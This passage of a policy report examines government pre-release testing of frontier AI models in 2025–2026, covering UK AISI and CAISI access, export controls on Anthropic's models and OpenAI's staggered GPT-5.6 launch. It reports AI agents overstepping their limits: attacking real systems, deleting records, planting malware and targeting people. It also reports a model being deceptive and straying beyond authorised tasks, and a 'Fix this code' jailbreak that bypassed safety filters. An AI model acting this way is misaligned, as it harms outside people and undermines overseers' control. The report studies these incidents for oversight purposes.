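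Developers credit government testers with changes in five cases: the three projects in the September 2025 posts, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The testers have confirmed some of these accounts, but only in general terms. On the day of the posts, the UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had given the institute deep access, including to non-public tools and details. Thirteen days later, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credited CAISI's research and evaluations with "concrete security improvements".

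These two statements support the companies' accounts of all three 2025 projects, but neither names a specific fix, and both refer readers to the companies' posts for details. The evidence for the changes to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 comes from OpenAI's own cards, which include UK AISI's reservations. Developers and testers therefore publicly agree that testing led to improvements in three of the five cases. The testers, who need continued access, also benefit from being seen as useful.

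OpenAI and UK AISI have reported different scores for GPT-5.5 on "The Last Ones", UK AISI's simulated company network. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that the model had finished it in one of ten attempts. UK AISI reported three of ten in May. In July, OpenAI gave the figure as two of ten in its card for GPT-5.6, where it warned that results for older models come from recent versions of them. With only ten attempts, chance could also explain the differences. In all three accounts, the model could sometimes take over the network, which is the finding that matters most for safety.

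## How consistently models reach testers before release

OpenAI and Anthropic have described cases where government testers had early access and found something worth fixing, but those accounts do not show how often models are released before government testers see them. Most of the evidence on this concerns Britain, where journalists, campaigners and MPs have repeatedly asked which models UK AISI received.

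### Missed releases in 2024 and 2025

The first reports that testers lacked access came in April 2024, less than six months after the Bletchley Park summit. Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not let the British institute test their newest models before release, although all three had backed the summit's statement on testing. Google DeepMind was the only leading developer that had allowed anything close to pre-release testing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to do.

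The Bletchley statement committed the companies to so little that they had not clearly broken a promise. Access improved later that year, when both governments tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release.

The next dispute concerned Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released on 25 March 2025. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking commitments that AI companies had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Time magazine reported that Google had shared the model with UK AISI only after releasing it. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, went through rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI.

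Both accounts can be true, since Google's reply did not claim that the British test came first. Google had described the March version as experimental and did not make the model generally available until June. A test in April would have been too late to affect the March release but in time to affect the June one. This is a weak defence, because the public could already use the experimental version, including any dangerous ability that testers might have found.

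### Totals without a list

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, according to NIST. UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by December 2025, according to its review of that year. Its parent department gave the same figure in its 2026 annual report.

CAISI's total counts evaluations and UK AISI's counts models, so one model could add three to CAISI's total if testers examined its hacking ability, knowledge of biology and safeguards separately. Both totals may include testing done too late to affect a release. UK AISI's total comes from two years of testing, which its *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises. It includes some open-source models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

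Neither government has published how many models it could have tested. UK AISI's 30 tests would cover three-quarters of frontier models if developers had released 40 in those two years, but only a quarter if they had released 120.

Even counting releases is difficult. Two Anthropic models from September 2026, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, have identical weights but different safeguards, so they could count as one release or two. Developers also improve a model without changing its name, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

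A useful list would give the version that testers received, the dates of their access and the date of each release decision. Neither government publishes one. Statements by developers, ministers and journalists allow only a partial list for Britain:

| Model | Release | Did UK AISI have access before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | Yes |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes |
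| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | No, only afterwards |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | July and August 2025 | Yes, including prototypes of the safeguards |
| Gemini 3 | November 2025 | Yes, according to a parliamentarian |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Yes |
| Mythos and Fable | By June 2026 | Yes, according to a minister |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | Yes |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | No |
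| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September 2026 | Reportedly not |

The list probably makes coverage look better than it is, because companies have more reason to mention a government test than to mention that there wasn't one. Confidentiality may hide some tests, though. The list has no models from Meta or xAI, and when a parliamentarian asked about both companies in January 2026, the minister declined to answer. It has no Microsoft models either, although Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to work with the institute on testing dangerous abilities and safeguards, according to UK AISI's blog.

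A "yes" in the table can also cover very different amounts of testing. UK AISI spent six hours of expert work on the jailbreak it found in GPT-5.5 and about three months on the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and both count as access before release.

### Scores for keeping voluntary commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the Biden administration had obtained from 2023 onwards. One of these was to have people inside and outside the company attack its models to find dangers. The scores were based on public evidence that a company met detailed criteria for each commitment. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was 52%.

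These scores partly measure how much companies disclose. A company that gave a government its model in secret would get no credit, while one that published a vague account of outside testing might get some. A company could also meet the testing commitment by hiring a private firm, because the commitment did not require government testers.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes a broader *AI Safety Index*. Its staff collect evidence from public documents and a survey of companies, and independent experts then grade each company in six areas. External testing before release is one item under risk assessment. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies a D or D−. The overall grade covers so many other subjects that it is weak evidence of whether a company shares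 models with governments.

Both assessments predate the American agreements of May 2026. Axios reported that five developers had agreements with CAISI by then, up from two in 2025. xAI and Google DeepMind might do better on external testing today if they have used their agreements. In September 2026, leading companies also signed a new self-regulation pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, so scores based on the 2023 commitments no longer cover everything the companies have promised.

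### Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without a British test

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Fable 5.1 went to the general public, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and hacking. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to approved organisations in the United States.

About a week later, the Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 before its release, although Anthropic had given access to comparable American organisations. British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeated the newspaper's claim that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, which is hard to reconcile with the history of Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Anthropic did not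 submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) made the narrower claim that Anthropic had never bypassed the institute before, which conflicts with Politico's 2024 report.

The missing test mattered to more people than the few organisations with access to Mythos 5.1, because Fable 5.1, which anyone could use, has the same weights. Testing Mythos would have measured what Fable could do without its safeguards. After the launch, UK AISI could still test Fable as an ordinary customer, but only with its refusals in place.

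Private testers did examine Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's system card for the two models, Trajectory Labs attacked them for about 74 hours and found no universal jailbreak. Another firm, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts about hacking and other subjects without getting anything an attacker could turn into a weapon. These good results do not make a government test redundant. UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of its tests on GPT-5.6, which four private organisations had also attacked. Anthropic's safeguards may be stronger than OpenAI's, and a British test before launch would have been one way to check.

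Anthropic wrote in the same card that outside testers' findings contribute to its launch decisions. UK AISI had nothing to contribute to this one.

### Washington asks to go first

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which is competing with CAISI for control of testing. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). President Trump and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had met at the United Nations on 22 September.

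A senior American official gave Politico two reasons for the government going first: it wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, and the developers are American companies. The official said that going first was "our policy with every new frontier model".

The security argument has some merit. A model that is very good at finding software weaknesses is dangerous until someone fixes them, and a copy in another country is one more copy to protect. UK AISI had also suffered its own security failure during a hacking test in July. But the institute is a government tester in an allied country, and its work can reveal dangers that American systems need protection from. The two countries' institutes had agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them.

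The claim about existing policy is harder to check. UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release three weeks earlier, which fits the policy only if American testers had already finished. The rule might be part of the framework for vetting models, which the White House decided not to publish (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, two days before Politico's story. Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that American officials wanted to review the companies' new models before foreign partners got them, and described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to UK AISI. If so, the institute had already lost its chance to test these models before release by the time the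 public learned of the request.

Britain's public response was restrained, but its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied the Trump administration in private. Before the request became known, the Cabinet Office had answered questions about Mythos 5.1 by saying that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", and pointing to the test of GPT-6 Astra. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model.

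Outside the government, people disagreed about how serious the change was. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, called the Mythos decision "just the start of what is to come" and thought Britain should not base its AI strategy on UK AISI's access for more than another two years. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that UK AISI has more capacity than CAISI. If American testers replace British ones, the number of models tested may stay the same while the amount of testing falls.

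### Why Anthropic may have withheld the model

Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision when the story broke. The White House's request is the most likely reason, but none of the reports gives the date of that request. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that the request prompted Anthropic to restrict access to Mythos 5.1. Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to give more organisations access at home and abroad, so officials clearly had some influence over who got the model.

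The July incident is another possible reason. Mythos 5, the previous model, took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions that UK AISI recorded. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic then paused some outside testing of hacking abilities and tightened its security. The institute had not yet resumed its own most dangerous hacking tests either. But the incident cannot be the whole explanation, because other kinds of testing were possible and OpenAI gave the institute GPT-6 Astra during the same period.

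The incident also made it more valuable to have the new model tested by UK AISI, which had seen the original behaviour and was well placed to check whether it had improved. In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5.

The restriction to American organisations does not explain the decision either. Ticong pointed out that Anthropic had limited Mythos 5 in a similar way and still let UK AISI test it.

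### How the missing test affected the release

The lack of a British test did not stop the release of Mythos 5.1 or Fable 5.1, and there is no sign that it delayed either. If Butcher's account is right, Anthropic released a frontier model without a British test at the White House's request. Butcher called it an order, but Politico and Reuters described it as a request, and none of the reports mentions a legal power behind it.

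The American government therefore influenced which government tested the model, but the release went ahead. This differs from American testers finding a danger and persuading Anthropic to change its plans. It also differs from the June export controls, which forced Anthropic to withdraw models already available.

UK AISI's voluntary agreements with developers did not protect its access to models. In practice, the institute needs permission from both the developer and the US government. The EU has also had difficulty getting access. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, and it still had no access to Mythos 5.1.

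### British access since October

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request after Narayan's lobbying. According to Butcher's summary, UK AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose story The Straits Times published as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

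Reuters described the reversal as permission for American developers to share models early. It does not require them to, and none of the reports named a model that the institute had received since.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days without access matches the time between Politico's story and the Telegraph's. The real gap was probably longer, because Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without a British test 40 days before the reversal became public. The institute did receive GPT-6 Astra during those 40 days.

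There is little public evidence of what Britain has received since. By 25 November, UK AISI's blog had no post about Mythos 5.1 or about any new pre-release test of a named model. On 23 October, the institute published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), which repeated the July incident in simulations and found that the model often attacked even when it said, if asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. But Mythos 5 had been available to selected customers for months by then, so this work does not show that early access had resumed.

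The blog is an incomplete record of the institute's tests. For example, it has no post devoted to the GPT-5.6 tests, which became public through OpenAI's system card. Access may therefore have returned to normal in October, but the only public evidence is press reports of a change in American policy.

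## Releases held back or reversed in 2026

Developers usually release frontier models on their own schedule, whether or not a government has tested them. The table lists the main exceptions of 2026. Developers held models back on their own initiative three times, OpenAI limited one launch at the White House's request, and the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models already in use.

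| Model | What happened | Who decided, and by what power | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organisations only, from 7 April | Anthropic, by its own choice | Nine weeks, until the public got a similar model with stronger safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5 | Withdrawn on 12 June, three days after launch | The Commerce Department, under export control law | 19 days |
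| Claude Mythos 5 | Withdrawn on 12 June | The Commerce Department, under export control law | 14 days for the first US organisations, longer for others |
| GPT-5.6 | Preview for about 20 companies from 26 June | OpenAI, at the White House's request | 13 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI dropped the planned October release | OpenAI, by its own choice | A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November |
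| Anthropic's next frontier models | Pause on general release, announced on 30 November | Anthropic, by its own choice | Until its misuse filters improve |

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. The model could find unknown flaws in software that experts had examined for decades, then combine several into a working attack by itself. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reported in *The week that changed AI* that Anthropic gave access first to 12 American technology and financial companies, then to about 40 more software companies. The programme, Project Glasswing, let them repair their own software before attackers had tools of the same strength.

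Anthropic also set the condition for ending the restriction. When it launched Fable 5 in June, it wrote that it had always hoped to offer such abilities to everyone, provided it could build safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

American officials influenced who received Mythos Preview. Anthropic consulted security agencies about the 40 additional companies, and the administration later approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. It also ended a telecommunications company's access at the government's request. Officials reportedly suspected one company on the longer list of ties to China, a concern about the customer rather than a finding about the model.

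There is no evidence that a government test led to the restriction. UK AISI's tests of the model are undated, so they may have come too late to affect the decision. The law firm HSF Kramer lists the US government among the model's early users, but officials may have received it after Anthropic decided to restrict it. Anthropic's own view of the model's abilities is enough to explain the decision.

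### What governments tested before Fable 5 came out

On 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two forms. It released Fable 5 to the public with filters that pass hacking requests to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic did not break down the hours by tester, so the governments' share is unknown.

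People close to Anthropic also described some form of official consent. One told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release date several times and that officials did not object (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Another told Reuters that the government had approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026). The first account is more plausible, because no official had the legal power to approve a release and the White House denied in July that it had given OpenAI any such approval.

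Executive Order 14409 was a week old at the time, and the agencies had not yet written the framework it called for. Several sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said the government had told Anthropic that Fable would be the order's first test case. Anthropic therefore launched Fable without an agreed standard for it to pass or fail.

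### The jailbreak that Amazon reported

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and was among the first users of Mythos Preview. Soon after the launch, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable identify security flaws despite its filters, and they told Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that the technique was essentially to tell the model "Fix this code". When asked to repair software, the model pointed out the software's vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

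On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, according to Herrera and Nolan. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, Axios reported, but the details of those calls are not public.

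Accounts differ on how serious the technique was. Fox Business, drawing on administration officials, reported that it gave users access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic got the opposite impression when it tried the same tasks on weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the demonstration attack, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

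Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask, and that AI models need to be able to answer them. Anthropic chose the reviewer and ran the comparison, so neither the review nor the comparison is fully independent. But anyone with access to the weaker models could repeat the comparison, whereas the more alarming account relies on unnamed officials. Based on the public evidence, Amazon had found a minor weakness.

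### The order of 12 June

Officials first spent hours on Friday, 12 June, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the models, one of them told Axios. An Anthropic source said instead that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain. The models were still available when a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic had switched them off by about 10 p.m.

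Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence to export a particular product. The letter cited a 2018 law on emerging technologies and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the extension of export controls to AI models unprecedented.

The letter restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic could comply only by switching off both models for everyone, including Americans, because it could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. The licence requirement covered foreign users inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, because under the rules on "deemed exports", giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the country counts as exporting it.

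The Commerce Department can also issue an is-informed letter quickly because it needs little agreement within the government. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not have to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Lutnick did not need their formal approval to impose the requirement.

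### The administration's reasons

Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to the copy Reuters saw. This reason had little to do with Amazon, and the government told Anthropic about the jailbreak separately. The two reasons would be connected if the jailbreak let foreign spies use abilities that Fable's filters were supposed to block, but the letter did not describe any such use.

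According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, another official told Axios that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. An official also told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration.

The administration also blamed Anthropic's conduct. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in its response to the warning. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the administration, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to cooperate and that officials had issued the order reluctantly. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and had received no details of the problem. In both accounts, Anthropic did not take the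 models down when officials asked.

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The growth of the Glasswing list had also alarmed security officials. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. If so, some officials wanted controls before anybody had found the jailbreak, and Amazon's report gave them an opportunity to act. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

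Kessler's testimony is the best evidence that government testing contributed to the order. He told the committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this work belonged elsewhere in the department and named CAISI. But he did not describe a CAISI finding, and Transformer later investigated and concluded that the evaluations had little influence.

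CAISI is also an unlikely source of the order because it reportedly thought highly of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original safeguards and an improved version and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary, and officials had told CAISI to pause its own public reports. CAISI may also have warned that the model was very dangerous without safeguards, and officials may have acted on that, but they could have raised that danger before the launch. Amazon's report is a much better explanation of why the order came three days after the launch.

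### Anthropic's reply and the terms of return

Anthropic obeyed the order and called it a misunderstanding. The company argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This is a strong objection, because developers and many security experts think no current model can resist every jailbreak. Officials were still asking for guardrails that nobody could bypass, according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan summarise.

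The company repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law, but said this order met none of those standards. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts wrote to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, asking them to lift the restrictions.

Anthropic's engineers met officials in Washington almost daily. Mythos 5 returned first. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use it, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The approved list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and Lutnick kept the right to change it at any time.

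Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed offline for another five days. On 29 June, Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026) reported that the Pentagon and the NSA had yet to agree to its return. The sequence in which the models came back suggests that officials were more comfortable controlling who used a powerful model than relying on its filters. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) pointed out that this sequence also restored the arrangement Anthropic had chosen for itself in April.

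The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Some Glasswing partners, including those abroad, waited longer for Mythos 5. DW reported that Lutnick attached conditions to the decision, under which Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet its commitments.

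Anthropic also added a new filter to Fable's safeguards that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but flags harmless programming requests more often. This change came from a private company's finding combined with a government order. Amazon had told Anthropic about the technique directly, so Anthropic might have blocked it without the order. But Anthropic regarded the technique as routine defensive work and might have decided that a stricter filter was not worth the annoyance to users.

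For future releases, Anthropic promised "designated government partners" expanded early access to any model that substantially advances abilities relevant to national security. The partners can test both the model and its safeguards before a broad release, and Anthropic will provide computing power and assign staff to work with them. These promises are more specific than anything in the published announcements of the CAISI agreements, but Anthropic did not commit to a minimum testing time or to waiting for the government's agreement before release.

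CAISI's tests may have helped to end the restriction and let the release go ahead. Officials had told Anthropic that they would lift the restriction once the company dealt with their security concerns, according to Fortune (2026). Lutnick then based his decision on an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He attributed the evaluation to the export control bureau, but Kessler's testimony suggests that such assessments come from CAISI.

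### GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model at the White House in early June. The Information reported that Altman told staff in the week of the launch that only a small group of partners would get the model at first, at the federal government's request. The national security concerns came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the president's science and technology office, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. The administration reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to have time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model.

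The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each one, and Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) also said that customers needed government clearance. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called the companies trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which suggests only that officials knew their names. OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the launch but had not expected officials to vet every customer.

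OpenAI wrote that such a process should not "become the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. It agreed because it thought this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". Like Anthropic, it wanted the administration to replace case-by-case decisions with a repeatable process.

A source told Axios that CAISI tested the model during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI had said at the start that the government supported a broad launch within weeks if the additional testing raised no concerns. Of all the releases in 2026, this one comes closest to depending on a government test result. A bad result could have extended the preview, and OpenAI had good reason to avoid a dispute two weeks after the government shut down a competitor's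 models.

CAISI's findings are not public. OpenAI disclosed the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI found, but not when the institute found them, so there is no way to tell whether the preview gave the company extra time to block them.

On 7 July, the source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and OpenAI announced that night that it would launch on 9 July. A White House official objected to the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official was right about the law, but OpenAI had limited its launch at the government's request and opened the model to everyone only after more testing and meetings with officials.

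Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) confirms that OpenAI staggered the release because of the request. The preview lasted 13 days, but the request may have delayed the broad launch by more or less than that, since there is no public record of when OpenAI would otherwise have opened the model to everyone.

### Decisions that developers made alone

In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, without any known request from the government. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

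OpenAI gave up a planned product because of the model's own behaviour, even though stronger filters against misuse might have allowed a launch. This was a more drastic step than any that developers have credited to a government test. OpenAI soon returned to the market, releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

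Government testers could have influenced the decision indirectly. On 28 September, the day the cancellation became public, UK AISI published its finding about unauthorised attacks by the earlier GPT-6 Astra. That behaviour resembles the fault reported in GPT-6.1 Astra, and the British work may have led OpenAI to look for it more carefully. But the finding concerned a different model, and the White House's request that month to let American testers go first makes a British test of GPT-6.1 Astra less likely. Reports attribute the cancellation to OpenAI's own testing.

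In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would not make new frontier models generally available until its filters against misuse had improved. The pause presumably still allows limited releases to approved organisations, like that of Mythos Preview.

Amodei announced two other delays at the same time, neither of them a release decision. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to work on security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted this. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only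 two to three days.

The pause on general releases could affect the public more, because it has no fixed end. Government testers had already prompted Anthropic to redesign its filters once, so their work may have contributed to Amodei's view that the filters need improvement. This is a guess, because his reported reasons do not include a particular government finding.

Most of the major launches of autumn 2026 went ahead, including GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.1. Neither government testers nor the developers have disclosed any finding that changed one of these launches.

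### Test findings compared with requests and orders

The next table applies the four conditions for crediting a change to government testers. It lists the return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and the broad launch of GPT-5.6 separately from the restrictions that preceded them, because testers had more time to influence the later decisions.

| Decision | Testers had access first | Findings arrived in time | Documented change | No other cause explains it as well |
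|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits Mythos Preview | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, narrower access | Not met, since Anthropic's own concern about hacking explains it |
| Commerce Department forces Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline | Yes | No adverse finding is public | Yes, a reversal | Not met, since Amazon's report and distrust of Anthropic explain it |
| Commerce Department lifts the controls | Yes | Probably | Yes, both models return | Unclear, since Anthropic also added a filter and made promises |
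| OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 | Probably | Unknown | Yes, narrower access | Not met, since the White House's request explains it |
| OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 broadly | Yes | Probably | Yes, wider access | Unclear, since OpenAI had planned this from the start |
| OpenAI drops GPT-6.1 Astra | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, a cancellation | Not met, since OpenAI's own tests explain it |
| Anthropic pauses general releases | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, a delay | Not met, since Anthropic's own view of its filters explains it |

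No decision clearly meets all four conditions. The two that come closest are decisions to release a model, and CAISI's results are secret in both cases. The restrictions all have a simpler explanation, either the developer's own judgement or pressure from officials outside the testing bodies.

The different treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 is further evidence that test findings were not decisive. The government forced Fable 5 off the market over a narrow jailbreak, although testers had spent thousands of hours on it without finding a universal one. UK AISI broke GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours, yet the model went on general release after a 13-day preview. Based on safeguards alone, officials had more reason to stop GPT-5.6 than Fable 5.

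One objection is that Fable was based on a more dangerous model. An official told Axios in June that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol could not build a complete working attack on the Chromium or Firefox browsers by itself under the conditions it tested. But it also reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much text. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 scored only modestly above Mythos Preview on hacking tests. The models may therefore have differed less in ability than in how the government treated them.

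The companies' behaviour differed more clearly. OpenAI agreed to a restriction before launch, while Anthropic had already released Fable and did not withdraw it when officials asked. American officials may also not have known about the British jailbreaks when they stopped objecting to GPT-5.6. Either explanation would mean that the outcome depended mainly on negotiations and on who had spoken to whom, and only slightly on the test results.

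Government pressure did, however, create opportunities for testing. CAISI got extra time with GPT-5.6 because the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad launch, and it tested Fable's new filter after the Commerce Department forced the model offline. In both cases officials intervened first, and the testers then helped determine whether the restriction could end.

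## What happened after testing

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google and UK AISI disclosed incidents in which AI agents had acted against outside people or computer systems without permission. Governments had tested several of the models involved, but apparently not for this behaviour. The best-documented incidents happened during hacking tests, with the filters against misuse switched off, so they are weak evidence of how the public versions behave.

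### Whether governments had tested the models

Anthropic found four incidents in its own evaluations. It disclosed three on 30 July and the fourth on 9 September. The same private partner had built all four exercises. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the connection open. The table also includes the two models involved in UK AISI's July incident.

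| Model | What it did | Known government testing | Did that testing cover the failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | Biology, with CAISI | No |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company and deleted records | Sabotage of safety research, by UK AISI | No |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped | None known | Does not apply |
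| Claude Mythos 5 | Put malicious software in a public library in one test and targeted real people in another | Safeguards of its public version, Fable 5, by both governments | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Took two unauthorised actions in one run | Hacking, safeguards, sabotage and monitoring, by UK AISI | Partly, since the tests revealed cheating |

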